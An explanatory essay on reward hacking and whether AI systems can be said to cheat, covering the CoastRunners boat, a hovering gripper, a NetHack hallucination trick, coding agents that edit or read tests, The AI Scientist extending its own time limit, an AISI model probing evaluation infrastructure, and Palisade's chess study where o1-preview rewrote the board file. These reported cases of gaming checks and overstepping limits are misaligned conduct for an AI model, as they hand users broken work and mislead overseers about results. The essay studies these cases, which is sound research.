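# Do AI systems look for shortcuts, and can a machine cheat?

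## What happens when an AI system takes a shortcut?

Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers set without doing what they intended. A program playing a racing game may keep collecting points and never finish the race. A program that writes software may alter the tests meant to check its work. Such cases go back decades, and the people who report them often use words for human misconduct, saying that the system looked for a shortcut, tricked its evaluators or cheated. Whether those words fit depends on what happened inside the system and in the process that built it, which can differ greatly even between cases that look alike.

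### Training, objectives and policies

Programmers choose a model and an objective for a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and the objective is a score for how well the model does. Training adjusts the values a little at a time so that the score goes up. (*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this equivalently as lowering a number that measures error.) The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns the system's inputs into actions, such as turning a boat's rudder or writing a word.

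Most of the well-known cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, such as a game, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, gives the hypothetical example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. Its owner wants everything in its place, but the robot gets as much reward for pushing the mugs under the table as for putting them away, so the reward doesn't favour tidying.

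Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer manages to write down, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. A reward hack satisfies the design specification but not the ideal specification.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a formal definition of a hackable proxy. Let J_P(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns on the written-down proxy, and J_T(π) the average total reward it would earn on the true objective. The proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so that J_P(π′) > J_P(π) while J_T(π′) < J_T(π). If we allow every stochastic policy, meaning every rule that may choose actions partly at random, then two reward functions that rank policies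 differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the system nothing to learn from. Narrower sets of policies do allow unhackable pairs. Proxies are therefore ordinarily hackable, though the theorem doesn't establish whether training will reach the bad policy in practice.

### Four cases

The most famous case dates from December 2016, when OpenAI was training agents on video games, including a boat race named CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the researchers assumed score and progress would rise together. Their agent instead settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets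 each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The problem came from the course as well as the scoring. Dharna and colleagues point out that with the targets laid out a little differently, or no lagoon, the circling would probably never have arisen.

One remedy is to let people judge the behaviour themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method in which a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The system fits a reward function to many such choices to predict which behaviour the person would prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on that prediction. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. On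 a grasping task, however, the evaluators saw the scene from only one camera, and a robot hand hovering between the camera and the object looked very much like a hand holding it. Evaluators approved clips of hovering, and the policy moved towards hovering. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

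Even a system that doesn't move about or collect reward can take a shortcut. An image classifier, for example, is trained to match the labels on example pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses classifiers that recognise cows well on grass but mislabel them on a beach. A network may also report a herd of grazing sheep when shown a green hillside with no animals on it. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so grass was a good predictor of "cow".

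Geirhos and colleagues also isolated the mechanism in a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned to classify them by position. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training pictures, so nothing in those pictures showed which rule the researchers intended. They therefore define a shortcut, without reference to motive, as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions.

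A strange case in *AI Finds A Way* involves NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. One research task gives a reward only when the agent finds the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The reward is so rare that an agent learning by trial and error has almost nothing to learn from. *Motif* (2023) therefore added a second reward, using a language model's preferences among the game's short messages to give the agent points along the way. The language model did not play the game itself. With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of attempts according to *Motif*, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations.

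When the researchers looked at how the agent was winning, they found that it almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, one monster among hundreds, turned up. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which in NetHack causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then found another monster and left it alone. If the agent survived, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software marked the task complete because it checked only for the Oracle's appearance.

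### The coding agent and its tests

Nobody had told any of these systems in words what not to do. Language models can be given such instructions, which changes the problem. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. Suppose a user gives one a project in which several tests fail. Each test is a short program that runs the code and compares the result with the right answer. The user asks the agent to make the tests pass and forbids it to edit them. The agent opens a test file, replaces the right answer with whatever the code already produces, runs the tests and reports success.

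*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to write a function that passed the tests in a second file, and was told not to modify that file. Some of the test files required two different outputs for the same input, so no honest solution could pass. Another language model then reviewed 42 attempts that contained a hack and labelled each of the 166 steps in which the agent wrote code. The labelling instructions list several kinds of hack, including modifying or disabling the tests. Other hacks obey the user's one explicit prohibition by leaving the test file unchanged, but still defeat the purpose of the request. For example, the function may keep a hidden count of how often it has run and change its answer accordingly, or it may read the test file to find out what to return.

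Whether the coding agent is doing what the boat did depends on how one defines reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define their term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which covers both cases. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, argues that such a broad definition conflates two phenomena. The first, "misspecified-reward exploitation", occurs when a system comes to earn high reward during training in a way its developers would have preferred not to reward. The boat is a clear example. Diagnosing this requires knowing what the training rewarded. The second, "task gaming", occurs when a model takes a shortcut on a task someone has set it in words. An observer can diagnose this from the request and the behaviour alone.

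Exploiting a faulty reward and gaming a task often go together, since a model that was rewarded for doctoring tests in training will probably doctor them later. But either can happen without the other. A chatbot that learns to flatter because its raters liked flattery has exploited a faulty reward without gaming any task. According to the post, training on documents about reward hacking can cause task gaming, and training can instill it even when the outcome labels are perfect. If that is right, the fact that a model edited a test file is weak evidence that its reward function was faulty.

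Dharna and colleagues classify shortcuts differently, by what the designers must fix. The score itself can reward the wrong thing, as with the boat, or the score can be reasonable but the environment can have an exploitable flaw, such as a bug in a physics simulator. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the environment together make up the task.

### Three senses of "looked for"

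Someone who says that an AI system looked for a shortcut may mean one of three things. The first is that training found the shortcut. Training is an optimiser, which means it searches among policies for those that score higher. The second is that the finished policy carries out the shortcut without considering alternatives, much as a person takes their usual route home. The third is that the system, while running, considered different ways to succeed and chose the shortcut. Only the third is close to what we mean when we say that a student looked for a way round an exam.

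For the cow classifier, the search for a shortcut happened entirely during training. Training adjusted the network until its labels were correct, and using the grass was an easy way to get correct labels. The finished network computes a label from the pixels of each new picture, without choosing whether to use the grass or the cow.

The boat's behavior is nearly as simple to explain. Training strengthened whatever earned points, and circling in the lagoon earned many. A learned rule linking the picture on the screen to the next movement would produce the well-timed turns, even though they can look planned, and nothing in OpenAI's account requires a more complex explanation. The gripper agent was trained on a number predicting human approval, which was higher when the hand hovered in a certain place. An agent can learn to put the hand there without any representation of a camera, an evaluator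 or a false belief, although the presence of a human evaluator makes it easier to interpret the behavior as deception.

The NetHack agent is harder to judge by eye, because waiting thousands of turns for one monster, eating it and then holding back from a fight looks like carrying out a plan. *Motif* also reports training results, which are better evidence. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model that supplied the extra points, keeping nearly the same meaning, training produced an agent that went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. When they changed the task so that success while hallucinating no longer counted, their method still did well, though with a lower success rate. Small changes to the rewards determined which policy emerged, so the search happened during training. Krakovna and colleagues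 had expected something similar, since a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. These experiments do not test whether the finished agent also compares options as it plays.

All three senses could apply to the coding agent. Earlier training may have rewarded edits to test files. The model may habitually change whatever file is preventing a passing result. Or it may have tried an honest fix, failed, and gone through the alternatives. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, lists behaviour that sounds like literal searching. One agent searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the exact wording of the bug it had to fix. Another identified the change human programmers had already made to fix its bug, and requested a copy. A third reasoned about what would make the grading software skip some of the tests.

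One example in *The Verification Horizon* needs more caution. The paper records as a warning sign that an agent recalled an instruction about not modifying the tests and then created a new file in the test folder. But as the agent quoted it, the instruction was that it did not "have to" modify the tests, which is hardly a prohibition. Adding a new file also leaves the existing tests unchanged.

A firmer example comes from The AI Scientist, a system built on language models to carry out machine-learning research by itself. Its makers gave each experiment two hours. Dharna and colleagues report that when one experiment ran over, the system did not make its code faster; it edited the code to raise the limit to four hours. The edit answered an obstacle that had just come up, which suggests a search during the run, although a habit picked up in earlier training, of removing whatever causes an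 error message, would look the same in a single example. To separate the two, someone would have to vary the obstacle and see whether the response varied sensibly with it. (A trained system that does search in this way is a learned optimiser, and it is disputed how often training produces one.)

### Why the words are in dispute

"Intention" and "intentionality" are easy to confuse. An intention is a commitment to act in order to bring something about, such as a plan to change a test file so that the test passes. Intentionality is the philosophical term for a much wider property, being about something. A memory of the test file or a belief about it has intentionality, even with no plan attached. A model might therefore have internal states that are about the tests without intending to do anything about them.

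Researchers use the language of deception inconsistently. OpenAI wrote in 2017 of policies that "trick the evaluators", and Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the gripper agent learned to "fool" the human judge. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that seek out hallucinations "to feign success", but they write that a different group of NetHack agents, which piled up points by killing weak monsters near the entrance, "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Feigning success requires knowing that one has not succeeded, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "feign" is a figure of speech.

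Geirhos and colleagues also describe a shortcut as if it were deliberate. They write that rats which seemed to distinguish colours in a maze had "tricked the researchers" by smelling the different paints. Later in the same paper, they warn against this kind of interpretation. They adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for the study of animals in 1903, and advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result.

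Calling a shortcut a "hack" means judging it by what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose reward depended on the height of a red block's underside. The designers wanted it to stack the red block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead. The same movements are a good result for someone testing whether a learning algorithm can increase a given score and a failure for someone who wants the blocks stacked.

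The purely mechanical vocabulary also has drawbacks. Morgan's rule is easy to apply to the boat and the cow classifier, because reward and correlation explain everything that anyone observed. But the coding agent was given the prohibition in a language it can process well enough to write working software. Describing its edit as merely the product of a badly chosen score leaves out that instruction and assumes something about the agent's training that can't be established from the edit alone.

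## What makes an act cheating?

A student who takes hidden notes into a closed-book exam cheats by almost anyone's standard. The student knows the exam forbids notes, breaks that rule to get a better mark, and gets one. Because all five conditions (a rule in force, a breach, an advantage, knowledge and intent) hold in this case, we rarely ask which of them the word "cheating" depends on. With AI systems, some of these conditions can be missing or uncertain. The coding agent that rewrote a forbidden test file broke an explicit rule, but its intent is uncertain, and the boat that circled in its lagoon broke no rule.

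### Rules, advantage and intent

The legal theorist Stuart Green complains in *Cheating* (2004) that moral philosophers have almost ignored the concept, usually treating it as a neutral word for failing to cooperate or as a vague term of disapproval. His own account has two elements. First, the rule broken must be mandatory, and it must tell people what to do rather than describe what they usually do. It must also regulate an activity rather than define it, and govern conduct rather than how someone such as a judge reaches a decision. Second, the rule must be fair and evenly enforced, and the cheater must break it intending to gain an advantage over someone with whom they have a cooperative, rule-governed relationship.

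That relationship helps distinguish cheating from other wrongs. A burglar breaks a rule for gain but doesn't cheat the householder, because the two weren't doing anything together. Green applies his account to tax evasion, where the parties do share a system of rules.

On this account, an act can be cheating even if it brings no advantage. A student whose hidden notes cover the wrong chapter has still cheated, because they intended to gain from them. It is less clear whether the student must also know they are breaking a rule. Suppose a student who wants a better mark uses a calculator, unaware that this particular exam bans them. The student cheated if intending to get a better mark is enough, but not if they must intend to get it by breaking the rule, since they didn't know the rule existed. The stricter reading, which makes knowledge of the rule part of intent, is closer to ordinary usage.

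An act can be cheating even if it breaks no written rule. Philosophy Now's *Galahad vs Odysseus* gives the example of tennis players in a match without officials who call a ball out when they suspect it was good. They violate only an unwritten code, yet everyone regards them as cheats. So "rule" has to include unwritten norms that the participants share, which will matter for machines that receive short instructions.

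Some philosophers of sport would drop the word "cheating" because they think it expresses strong disapproval without picking out a distinct kind of wrong. MacRae (2024), in *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, defends the concept against them, partly by tying it to the role of competitor. Officials can't cheat on this account, so a referee who takes a bribe is corrupt rather than a cheat. If MacRae is right, we should ask whether an AI system was a participant in an activity before asking whether it broke one of the activity's rules.

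### Playing a game and only seeming to

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as trying to bring about a specific state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the player accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. A golfer, for example, tries to get a ball into a hole. Carrying it there by hand would be quicker, but that would not be playing golf. Suits calls the player's acceptance of such rules the lusory attitude, from the Latin for play.

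He contrasts the player with people who lack part of this attitude. According to the summary in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), a cheat recognises the game's goal but not its rules, a trifler recognises the rules but not the goal, and a spoilsport recognises neither. Someone who makes only legal chess moves but tries to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern is a trifler.

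The boat looks more like a trifler than a cheat. It stayed within the game's rules, which the software enforced anyway, and did not try to finish the race. The comparison is imperfect because a trifler understands the rules and has some other aim, and nothing suggests that either was true of the boat.

Suits also thought that a cheat cannot really win. In ordinary work, a person can break a rule and still achieve the original end. A driver who speeds still reaches the airport. In a game, winning means getting there within the rules, so a card player who cheats to take the pot has exchanged the end of winning for the end of getting money. This leads to a puzzle that Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge. Each of the following looks true, but they can't all be:

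1. Someone who is playing a game at a given moment is following its rules at that moment.
2. Someone who is cheating at a game at a given moment is violating its rules at that moment.
3. Someone who is cheating at a game at a given moment is playing it at that moment.
4. Cheating is possible.

Wolf-Root gives up the third claim, holding that a golfer who nudges the ball a millimetre with her foot is not playing golf at that instant, though she may be playing just before and just after. Ridge's counterexample is a tournament chess player whose first two moves are illegal and who therefore loses the game and rating points. It seems odd that someone could lose a game they never played. Wolf-Root replies that this "loss" is bookkeeping, like the elimination of a sprinter who never turns up for a heat.

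Wolf-Root also offers a separate reply, which distinguishes constitutive rules from regulative ones. Constitutive rules settle what counts as a move in the game, while a player who breaks a regulative rule is still playing but incurs a penalty. If the rule against two illegal moves in a row is regulative, the chess player did play, and lost. Wolf-Root takes cheating to involve constitutive rules, while Green excludes rules that define a practice. Chess gives some support to both views. Moving a bishop straight forward instead of diagonally breaks a rule that defines chess, but a beginner who does so openly has made a mistake. The same move becomes cheating when a player makes it secretly to gain an advantage, so breaking a constitutive rule is not enough on its own.

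In *The Rules of the Game*, Suits imagines what would follow if nobody accepted the rules. Ivan and Abdul, two retired generals, break the rules of every game whenever they can escape detection or retribution. In their last chess match, Ivan moves his queen illegally to give check, and Abdul puts the queen in his pocket. Ivan rearranges the pieces so that Abdul's king is in checkmate and claims victory. Abdul throws everything but his king to the floor and points out that the king is free to move. Ivan then glues the king to the board, Abdul brings out solvent, and they fight. "Checkmate" no longer means anything between them, because the word describes only a position that both sides reached by legal moves.

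### Keeping the letter of a rule

Much reward hacking breaks no stated rule, and is closer to what English speakers call gaming the system. The computer scientist Robin Hill, in *Gaming the System*, describes gaming as activity that follows the rules but thwarts their intention. Her example is a club that assesses applications for membership. Someone games the system by understanding the club's rules well enough to construct an application that satisfies them but isn't what the founders want. The club would then normally refine its rules to exclude that application and others like it.

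Hill suspects that however carefully the founders refine R, some X will still satisfy the rules and defeat the purpose, and that the rules will also exclude some applicants the club would have liked. She doesn't prove either claim. The gap between M and G is the same kind of gap as the one between a written objective and what its designers want.

Hill's account requires less of a mind than Green's. The person gaming the system must grasp the rules but need not understand what the system is for, and may simply be trying to get something done. Hill still defines gaming as discovery and exploitation "by an agent", and she excludes people who naively get a result by unexpected but harmless means. The boat's circling has the structure X ∈ M, X ∉ G, but the boat probably didn't discover or grasp anything, since training did the discovering.

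A coding agent breaks a rule if it edits a test file it was told not to edit. If it only reads the answers out of the file, it games the request instead. A stricter ban on editing could therefore lead an agent to switch from breaking the rule to gaming the request, and the user would still not have working code.

### Cheats without minds

Biologists apply the word "cheating" to organisms that nobody thinks have intentions. Some bacteria release molecules that collect iron, which neighbouring cells can also use. A cell that uses the iron but makes none of the molecules avoids the burden of producing them. *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* defines cheats as individuals who avoid the burden of cooperation but benefit from the cooperation of others, and lists examples from genes and viruses to animals.

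Other biologists have objected that the word misleadingly implies cognitive intent. In *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating* (2014), Ghoul, Griffin and West answered them with a formal justification that treats the individual as a "maximizing agent", as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. They define cheating as a trait that increases the cheat's inclusive fitness and reduces a cooperator's. Inclusive fitness is reproductive success counting an individual's effects on its relatives. They use deception to classify cheats, not to define them. Their other three distinctions are whether the cheat could have cooperated, whether it exploits its own species, and whether it always cheats or only in some circumstances.

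In the biological definition of cheating, natural selection takes the place of human intent. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* defines cooperation as an act or trait that selection maintains because it benefits another individual, which excludes benefits that others receive as a by-product. The trait has a function because it persisted through its benefit to others, and a cheat benefits from that function without contributing to it.

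This definition is strict. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, a study of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, compared how many spores each strain produced alone and in mixed populations. A strain that made significantly fewer spores alone than the normal strain was a defector. A strain that did proportionally better in a mixture than alone was exploiting its partners. Only a defector that outperformed its partners by exploiting them was a cheat. Many supposed cheats may fail such tests. According to UC Santa Barbara, a working group reviewed the ecological evidence on species that cooperate with each other and found many low-quality partners, but little support for calling them cheaters. To count as cheating, a behaviour had to give one partner an advantage and put the other at a disadvantage.

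A similar definition for machines could replace selection with training. Training strengthened the simulated gripper's hovering because it received approval for a grasp it had not made. One could call the policy a cheat in the biological sense without implying anything about what it knew. But this sense is hard to extend beyond training. When a finished coding agent doctors a test for a user, the behaviour doesn't become more common unless developers later train on that outcome. The machine definition also still involves the designer's intent, because people chose the gripper's task, whereas nobody intended the bacterium's iron-scavenging molecules to do anything.

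### How evaluators use the word

Organisations that test AI models define cheating for their own purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment, within a set scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside the scope or against the explicit rules to achieve a goal by a shortcut that the task was not meant to permit or should not permit. AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

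One of AISI's evaluations was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model being tested tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. Under the definition, this is cheating whether or not the model understood that the infrastructure was off limits. AISI acknowledges that models that describe such actions as permitted may have genuinely misunderstood.

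The definition requires some purpose, since the model must act "in order to achieve a goal", but it doesn't require deception or knowledge of wrongdoing. Elsewhere on the same page, AISI returns to the everyday meaning when it explains "successfully cheated" as not having been caught. That suggests concealment, because a rule-breaker who isn't hiding anything has no particular reason to avoid being caught.

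In late 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a definition of cheating on evaluations that depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. The solution need not break an explicit rule, and NIST doesn't try to determine whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was unwelcome. NIST reasons that an evaluation is meant to measure an ability, and that a score obtained through an unintended solution may reflect something else. Such solutions can also make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep more closely to what the instructions meant.

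An act can be cheating under one of these definitions but not the other. Users of a popular bug-fixing test found that agents were searching a project's stored history for information about its future state. By NIST's standard, this is cheating regardless of the instructions, because the test exists to measure bug-fixing. By AISI's standard, it depends on whether the scope or rules excluded the history. A finding that a model "cheated" in NIST's sense means that a score is unreliable, but it is very little evidence about the model's honesty.

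### The chess study

The best-known case where this matters comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In February 2025, Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a study of language models playing against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than the models or any human.

The researchers instructed each model to win against a powerful chess engine and encouraged it to look around its environment. According to Fortune (2025), the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for running commands. A shell can also give access to files, including those that run the game. The researchers gave each model a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning before each move. The basic prompt contained no instruction against cheating.

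TIME, which had early access to the results, reported that the team ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37 percent of trials and succeeded in 6 percent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not hack at all. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after a hint. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the hint was that normal play would not succeed. The seventh model was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. *Explanatory Engagement* also lists OpenAI's o3 among the models that tampered with the game without a hint.

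In one trial, o1-preview was losing to the chess engine Stockfish and wrote that it needed to change its approach completely. It wrote that its task was to win against the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions, gave itself a dominant position, and made Stockfish resign. Ivan does much the same to Abdul in Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper*. Other attempts involved using Stockfish itself to choose moves or overwriting the game's scripts.

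The researchers concluded that such reasoning models "will often hack the benchmark by default", as quoted in Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. "Often" describes o1-preview better than R1. Ladish told TIME that the rates should be treated as approximate because developers change their models without notice. The team had left out early tests in which o1-preview hacked more often, because its rate later fell. Volkov thought the study probably underestimated R1's success, since heavy demand on DeepSeek's service had limited the model's thinking time. The behavior has continued since then, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in models from all the frontier companies.

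Critics didn't dispute that the models edited the files, but they denied that this was cheating, because no rule in force forbade it. A programmer can properly edit a chess file to check that Stockfish resigns correctly, and a player can do so to practise finishing off a won position. Editing the file is cheating in a tournament, where people take the result as a sign of skill. One critic imagined a person locked in a room whose door opens only when a chess engine loses. Hardly anyone would call the prisoner a cheat for editing the game file to get out. The model had free access to the files, an invitation to explore, an opponent it could not beat and an instruction to win. It could reasonably have interpreted the task as a puzzle about a computer system, with chess as the setting.

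One of the researchers conceded some ambiguity but held that the case was still much closer to cheating than not. He argued that chess has well-defined rules, that the models know them, and that most people who mention a game of chess mean the ordinary game. Most of the models also did not tamper by default, which he took as some evidence that models could read the task as an ordinary game. The team had tried other wordings, including one without the invitation to look around, and he suggested that further experiments could spell out the rules or tell the models not to cheat.

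The critics have the stronger argument about the rules of chess. Those rules are the same in a tournament and in the locked room, so the fact that a model knows them doesn't show whether they applied to this task. The comparison between models is more useful but still inconclusive. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered after a hint, so they were capable of trying. Before the hint, they may have refrained because they treated the task as ordinary chess, or they may not have generated the idea. TIME's report left open whether o1 and o3-mini refrained because of a narrow fix or a broader change in their training.

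The sentence about not needing to win "fairly" has been the most damaging piece of evidence against o1-preview, and it supports both sides. It distinguishes a fair win from a win of some other sort, so the model had some representation of what chess players would object to. But it also reads as a conclusion that fairness was no part of this task. In Suits's terms, the text treats winning as a technical job, for which the most efficient means are appropriate, and never takes up the lusory attitude. A person who reasoned that way might be wrong about what the researchers wanted without being a cheat. (Whether such written reasoning reflects what actually produced the action is a further question.)

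Another participant in the dispute thought the critics were applying a new and unfair standard, since nobody had required the boat to be malicious before calling its behaviour specification gaming, and the chess result is interesting for the same reason. That is a good defence of the paper's title, but it doesn't justify "cheat" in Green's sense, which also requires someone over whom the model sought an unfair advantage. Stockfish is a program, and the researchers had built the situation to see whether something like this would happen.

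The table sets the five conditions against the student, the iron-using bacterium and the three AI cases.

| Case | Rule in force | Breach | Advantage gained | Knowledge of the rule | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with hidden notes | Yes, the exam's ban on notes | Yes | Usually a better mark | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium that makes no iron-scavenging molecules | No; selection maintains a cooperative trait | None, though it withholds its contribution | Yes, if its fitness rises at the cooperators' expense | None | None; a history of selection stands in for it |
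| Boat agent | Only the game's own rules | No | A higher score | No evidence of any | Nothing observed requires it |
| Chess models that tampered | Disputed; the prompt did not forbid editing files | Only if the rules of chess applied | A win in 6 percent of o1-preview's trials, none for R1 | They knew chess; whether they took its rules to apply is unclear | Suggested by o1-preview's written reasoning, but disputed |
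| Coding agent | Yes, the user's ban on editing the tests | Yes | A passing result; any benefit to the agent depends on its training | The ban was in its instructions | Unsettled; it may have been habit or choice |

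## Does being trained on an objective give a system that goal?

A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't trying to do so. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. The same distinction applies to the coding agent that rewrites a test file. A history of reward for passing tests could explain why the agent does this, but it wouldn't establish that the agent was seeking the reward.

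### One step of policy-gradient training

Suppose a policy for a coding task can either take a shortcut, such as rewriting the test, or do honest work. The shortcut always earns a reward of 1. Honest work sometimes fails, so its average reward is 0.6. The policy consists of one number for each action, and the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to its number. At the start, the shortcut has a probability of 0.1 and honest work 0.9, so the policy's average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

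Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, move each number in the direction that raises the average reward. For a policy of this form, the slope for an action is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average:

- shortcut: 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = +0.036
- honest work: 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.64) = −0.036

A step of size one adds these amounts to the two numbers, which changes the gap between them by 0.072. The gap is the log-odds of the shortcut, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of honest work. The log-odds go from about −2.197 to −2.125, and the probability of the shortcut goes from 0.1 to about 0.107. The next steps are larger, because the slopes grow as the two probabilities approach each other, and after 18 steps the policy takes the shortcut more often than not. (Real training estimates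 the slopes from a sample of attempts, so its steps are noisier.)

Nothing in this policy represents reward. The figures 1 and 0.6 appear in the training process's update rule, and the policy holds only the two numbers that the updates produce. If the developers stop training and then make the shortcut worthless, the policy will keep taking it just as often. A different kind of policy might store a predicted reward for each action and take the action with the higher prediction. Lowering the stored prediction for the shortcut would change that policy's choice at once. By the end of training, both policies could be taking the shortcut nearly every time, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by counting shortcuts.

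The formula also means that no reward, however large, can strengthen a shortcut the policy never tries, because an action with a probability of zero has a slope of zero. The policy has to first try the shortcut for some other reason, such as chance or, in a language model, patterns learned from human text. In this example, the system "looked for the shortcut" only in the sense that training tried actions and strengthened the ones that earned reward. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, more than enough to represent reward, but the example shows that training on a reward doesn't require such a representation.

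### Does reward become the target?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained by policy-gradient methods. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without getting reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin is processing information about rubbish and bins when it does so, so training strengthens the computations that deal with rubbish. Training strengthens computations about the reward signal only if they were already helping to produce the behaviour.

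Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that this doesn't show that it produces systems that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people don't aim to have as many descendants as possible. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will arrive at the reward-maximising policy, but Turner pointed out that their conditions fail in practice. They require the agent to try every available action, and an agent that did so even once in the real world would soon destroy itself.

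He also argued that a capable robot that already cared about tidiness might avoid pressing its own reward button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead. This argument is weaker than the others because it applies only to a robot that understands its own training and objects to being changed by it.

When later reports of reward hacking in language models seemed to refute Turner, he answered that the term covers two different things. One is acting on the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. The other is finding an unintended solution, such as writing a function that returns the expected test answers. He held that almost all observed cases are of the second kind. He also did not accept a model's written reasoning as proof of the first kind, because a model that writes "to get higher reward" may be using the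 phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how its training texts describe AI systems.

Turner is right that ordinary reward hacking doesn't refute his view, but it doesn't confirm it either. An agent that edits a test usually raises both its reward and its apparent success, so the same edit could come from an agent seeking reward, one seeking to pass tests, or one with a habit of changing whatever file stands in the way. Telling these apart requires a case where reward and the task conflict. Turner says it would count against his view if a system chose more reward without the task over the task without more reward, in over 70 percent of cases and across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and it must have acquired the tendency from standard training rather than from instructions to maximise reward. He predicts that this won't arise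 spontaneously.

Some critics think that the original argument covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. A system that chooses actions by predicting their reward does have reward as its target, and Turner accepts this for an idealised agent defined that way. Language models are a harder case because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so from the start it can strengthen computations that involve the concept. Turner concedes that he overlooked this in 2022 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. One critic goes further and says that language models hack their rewards because they optimise reward. Another participant asked for a theorem or a paper to support this, and the question remained open.

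An intermediate position seems closer to the evidence on coding agents. On this view, a model such as OpenAI's o3 behaves as if it were trying to "solve the task", sometimes by odd methods that training never specifically rewarded. What counts as solving the task is closer to what the reward measured than to what the user meant, so it can include tampering with tests. Such a model might still have no tendency to seize control of its own reward. The line between tampering with a task and tampering with reward is not always clear. In one case, a model told to minimise a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The model altered its reward function if the timer is part of that function, but only falsified an input if the timer is separate from it, as a camera would be.

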